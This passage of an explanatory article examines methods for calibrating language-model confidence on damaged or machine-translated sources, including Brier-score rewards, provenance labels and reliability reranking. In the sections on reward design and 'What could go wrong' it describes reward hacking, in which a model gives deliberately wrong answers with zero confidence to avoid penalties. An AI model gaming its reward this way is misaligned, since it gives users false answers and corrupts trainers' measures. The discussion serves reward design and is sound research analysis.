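| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.407 → 0.311 | 0.657 → 0.679 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.437 → 0.344 | 0.654 → 0.723 | +1.7 |

The average error fell from 0.405 to 0.296, which Liu and colleagues report as a gain of 10.9% (percentage points). They also report a gain of 8.0% outside the training domain, but that test used two of the same datasets and only raised the number of passages from three to five. Tests with real search results are better evidence that the training generalises. In those tests, the error fell by 14.6 points with one search method and 19.1 with another.

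A model can lower its calibration error just by being less confident about everything. The ranking scores suggest that Llama got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The DeepSeek version of Llama improved much less on this measure, so lower confidence overall may explain more of its gain in calibration.

The reasoning in the examples mattered too. When the researchers left out the judgements of the passages and trained the models on the same answers and confidence figures alone, the error fell much less in two models and rose in the other two.

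### When memory can't help

The first rule is a poor fit for damaged pages. Liu and colleagues defend it as a cautious choice when a model can't tell which passage is right. They accept that a contradictory passage may be correct and the model's memory may be out of date. But a model has no useful memory of a recent event or an obscure town's budget.

When two separate translations disagreed in the earlier ten-value example, each one's figure still had a 0.43 probability of being correct. A model that ignored both translations and knew nothing about the subject would assign 0.1 to every value. It would also lose the chance to find the error by comparing the translations.

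The study's results also give some reason to doubt relying on memory. With the same simple prompt, the four models had average calibration errors of 0.54 to 0.68 without any passages and 0.42 to 0.52 with passages from a keyword search. That comparison covers all retrieved passages, not just contradictory ones, but it suggests that these models' confidence in answers from memory is a poor guide to whether those answers are correct.

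For damaged pages, a better rule would be to keep both readings, estimate how likely each is to be a copying error, and look for the original. The model's memory would count as one more source, with more weight on familiar subjects. Kawada and Kellis similarly argue that training should account for the model's own errors and the sources' reliability and shared origins.

### Rewarding honest confidence

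NOVA trains a model to imitate selected responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries out responses, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

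reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score.

Suppose the answer is right with probability *p*. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², so the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty that disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

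For the damaged figure that is right with probability 0.76, a model that states 0.76 as its confidence gets an average reward of 0.578. Stating 0.95 lowers the average to 0.542, and claiming certainty lowers it to 0.520. Under the usual reward, all three would average 0.76.

The formula fails with some measures of confidence. The logarithmic score, another common measure, has no limit on its penalty. Under that score, a model that gives an answer with a 0.48 probability of being right, and honestly reports that confidence, earns an average of −0.21. It would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose with zero confidence, which earns 0. The Brier penalty is never more than 1, which removes this incentive.

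Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. The out-of-domain columns show averages across six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, out of domain | Calibration error, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
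| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting had much less effect. Telling the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

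The out-of-domain error of 0.21 suggests that a model trained on bad scans might be well calibrated on other bad scans but far too confident about translations.

Later papers develop the idea further. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a range of possible answers, which could help when a smudged digit might be a 3 or an 8.

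### A proposal for damaged pages

Combining these methods for damaged text would take four changes, and nobody seems to have tested the combination.

A model could be trained on paired pages made the same way as those in the paired test, but with different invented facts and different damage. Researchers who correct computer transcriptions of handwriting and scans already build similar pairs. *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026) describes training a correction model on a text recogniser's output paired with the correct text. The researchers added random errors to 20% of the outputs so that the model wouldn't learn only that recogniser's mistakes.

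The examples shouldn't be chosen as NOVA chose them, by picking the one with the lowest Brier score for each question, because that favours right answers stated with 100% confidence even if the damaged page justified only 76%. The calibration reward avoids this problem because it averages over successes and failures.

**Judging the page before answering.** In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) show why rewarding only the final answer may not be enough. They trained small models to answer questions with help from two other AI agents. In five earlier rounds, one agent had always been right and the other always wrong. They then swapped the agents' roles, so that the one with the good record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the records should have done much worse after the swap.

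When the agents showed their reasoning, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths, and it rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding. Ignoring the records did little harm here because the model could judge the reasoning directly. But a reader often can't check a damaged figure, and then the copy's history is the main evidence.

Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The model first saw only the agents' records and earned a reward for naming the reliable agent, then used its assessment to answer. Similarly, before seeing the question, a model could mark the details on a damaged page that might have changed. Trainers could then check those marks against the record of the damage.

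A model could be trained with a reward that scores its confidence in each name, number and date separately. A single confidence figure for a whole answer would not show that a name was intact but a price was garbled. *LoVeC* (2025) describes a similar reward, which compares confidence with correctness for each statement in a long answer.

The reward has to depend on the true facts, not on agreement with the source. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes training that rewards claims consistent with the supplied evidence. That is sensible for clean sources, but on the translated bridge article it would reward "$12,375 million". In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) showed the general danger with a very small model and artificial questions. They rewarded the model equally for following hints from an informative source and from a useless one, and it learned to follow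 both.

The calibration reward already gives the agent a reason to look for the original. Finding a clean copy raises the probability that the figure is right from 0.76 to 0.95, so the expected reward rises from 0.76² to 0.95², a gain of 0.325. If a search has a 30% chance of finding the original, it adds about 0.10 to the expected reward, and the agent should search whenever the penalty for searching is smaller than that. If the agent already has a clean copy, finding another doesn't raise the expected reward.

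In a long task, it can be hard to tell which search helped. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proposes replaying an agent's decisions to find out.

### What could go wrong

Blanket scepticism would reduce the model's reward very little. If half of the training figures are clean and half are damaged, as in the earlier Brier score example, a model that tells them apart gets an average reward of 0.740, and one that always states a confidence of 0.855 gets 0.731. Such a small difference might not affect what the model learns.

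Doubling the Brier penalty would again reward deliberate mistakes. The expected reward for honest confidence would become 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. This risk may be small in practice. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Damani and colleagues tried rewards that allowed such cheating and didn't show clear evidence of it on practical datasets. Including worse damage would be safer. If the damaged figures were right only 48% of the time, a model that stated the same confidence for everything would lose 0.055 instead of 0.009.

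A model might also learn to judge sources by the marks of artificial damage. If every training page with scattered wrong letters also has wrong figures, the model may learn to discount any page with a typo and rely on every fluent translation. The training set should therefore include badly damaged pages with correct figures and clean-looking pages with wrong figures, made with several scanners and translation systems.

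Even training on damage that closely matches the test damage may not help much. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) reports tests of search models for ancient languages on text with simulated transcription errors. Training on similar errors raised the share of searches that ranked the right sentence first from 20% to 24%, while the best score on clean text was 61%.

Penalising translated style is harder to prevent, because even a well-calibrated model can do it. Suppose half of the pages that sound translated are machine translations whose figures are right 76% of the time, and half are by careful human translators whose figures are right 95% of the time. A model that can't tell them apart scores best by stating 85.5% confidence in figures from either group, which is right on average but undervalues the human translators' work. Training on more examples from careful translators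 would raise that average but wouldn't help the model tell the two groups apart. The model needs better evidence than style, such as a note saying that software translated the page.

Finally, the model could learn to hedge unhelpfully. Confidence figures in training don't guarantee useful wording, so developers could reward a warning only if it names a detail that is doubtful, and penalize warnings about sound details. The over-hedged answer about the bridge would then get no reward for its warnings.

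The reward also has to discourage worthless details without making answers empty. The calibration reward alone never favours leaving a detail out, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a separate reward for accuracy that charges a fixed cost ε for each claim:

reward = Σ (*z* − ε)

With this reward, a claim is worth making only if its chance of being right is greater than ε. With ε set at 0.6, the model would omit details at about the same point as it would under the invented scores in the discussion of OpenAI's Model Spec. A model rewarded only for factual accuracy can score well with very short answers, so *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that also counts detail and relevance.

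### Labels and reliability scores

Developers can also change what the model receives instead of retraining it. They can add a provenance label, which records how a text reached the system (for example, that software translated it from Russian, and the address of the original), or a reliability score, which is a number that rates the source. Both work with models that the developer can't retrain. A label can also supply facts that no training could teach a model to extract from the text, such as the original language of a fluently translated page.

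Models make too little use of either remedy. Guo and colleagues gave two small models four-choice questions with a hint from a predictor, and told them how often the predictor was right. If that rate is *r* and the predictor's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, the hint should multiply the odds on the suggested answer by 3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*). Raising *r* from 5% to 95% should therefore increase the odds 361-fold, but on average they rose about 4.3-fold in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5-fold in Gemma 4 E2B.

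Both models moved towards the hint even when the predictor was right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance. In another test, hints appeared inside a mock retrieved page, and a warning not to trust the page weakened their effect but didn't remove it.

Larger models have a similar problem with real sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a certain figure. The correlation between how far a model moved its answer and the site's reliability ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, where 1 would be perfect. The site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5, did no better.

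Asking the models to rate the site first raised the correlation to 0.09. Their ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with independent ratings. But how far the models moved correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings, so giving them perfect ratings would solve only part of the problem.

The retrieval system can instead apply the score itself, before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source:

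score = similarity × reliability weight

On 120 health documents, this raised the precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The test depended on metadata that revealed which sources were weak, and damaged pages often lack such metadata.

A single weight for a whole page also treats its gist and its details as equally reliable. If the translated bridge article has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, multiplying them gives a score of 0.45. A clean article about a different bridge, with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.95, scores 0.57 and ranks higher, although only the translated article contains the answer. A better approach would be to rank pages by relevance and use reliability when judging their details.

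Reliability scores can also come from checking sources against one another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that scores sources this way, then takes a vote weighted by the scores. Sites that copy the same error could raise one another's scores, so the system should first group pages with a common origin.

False labels are another risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could steer a model's judgement with misleading descriptions of sources. For example, a spun page could claim to be a verified human translation. The retrieval system should therefore write the labels itself, keep them separate from the page's text, and treat any claims on the page as part of the evidence.

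*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) describes training a model to use a credibility level attached to each document. For damaged pages, a similar label could name the kind of damage, and training could teach the model how that damage affects the reliability of each detail.

Putting a few examples in the prompt can't reliably replace such training. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) found that examples didn't reliably improve the extraction of details from OCR text. Without examples, the model that did best on clean text was not the one that did best on OCR text in 10 of 27 comparisons, so developers should choose a model by testing it on damaged pages.

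Labels are the easier place to start. Writing them requires records such as the original text, the translation system and the date, which would also help to build the paired pages for training.
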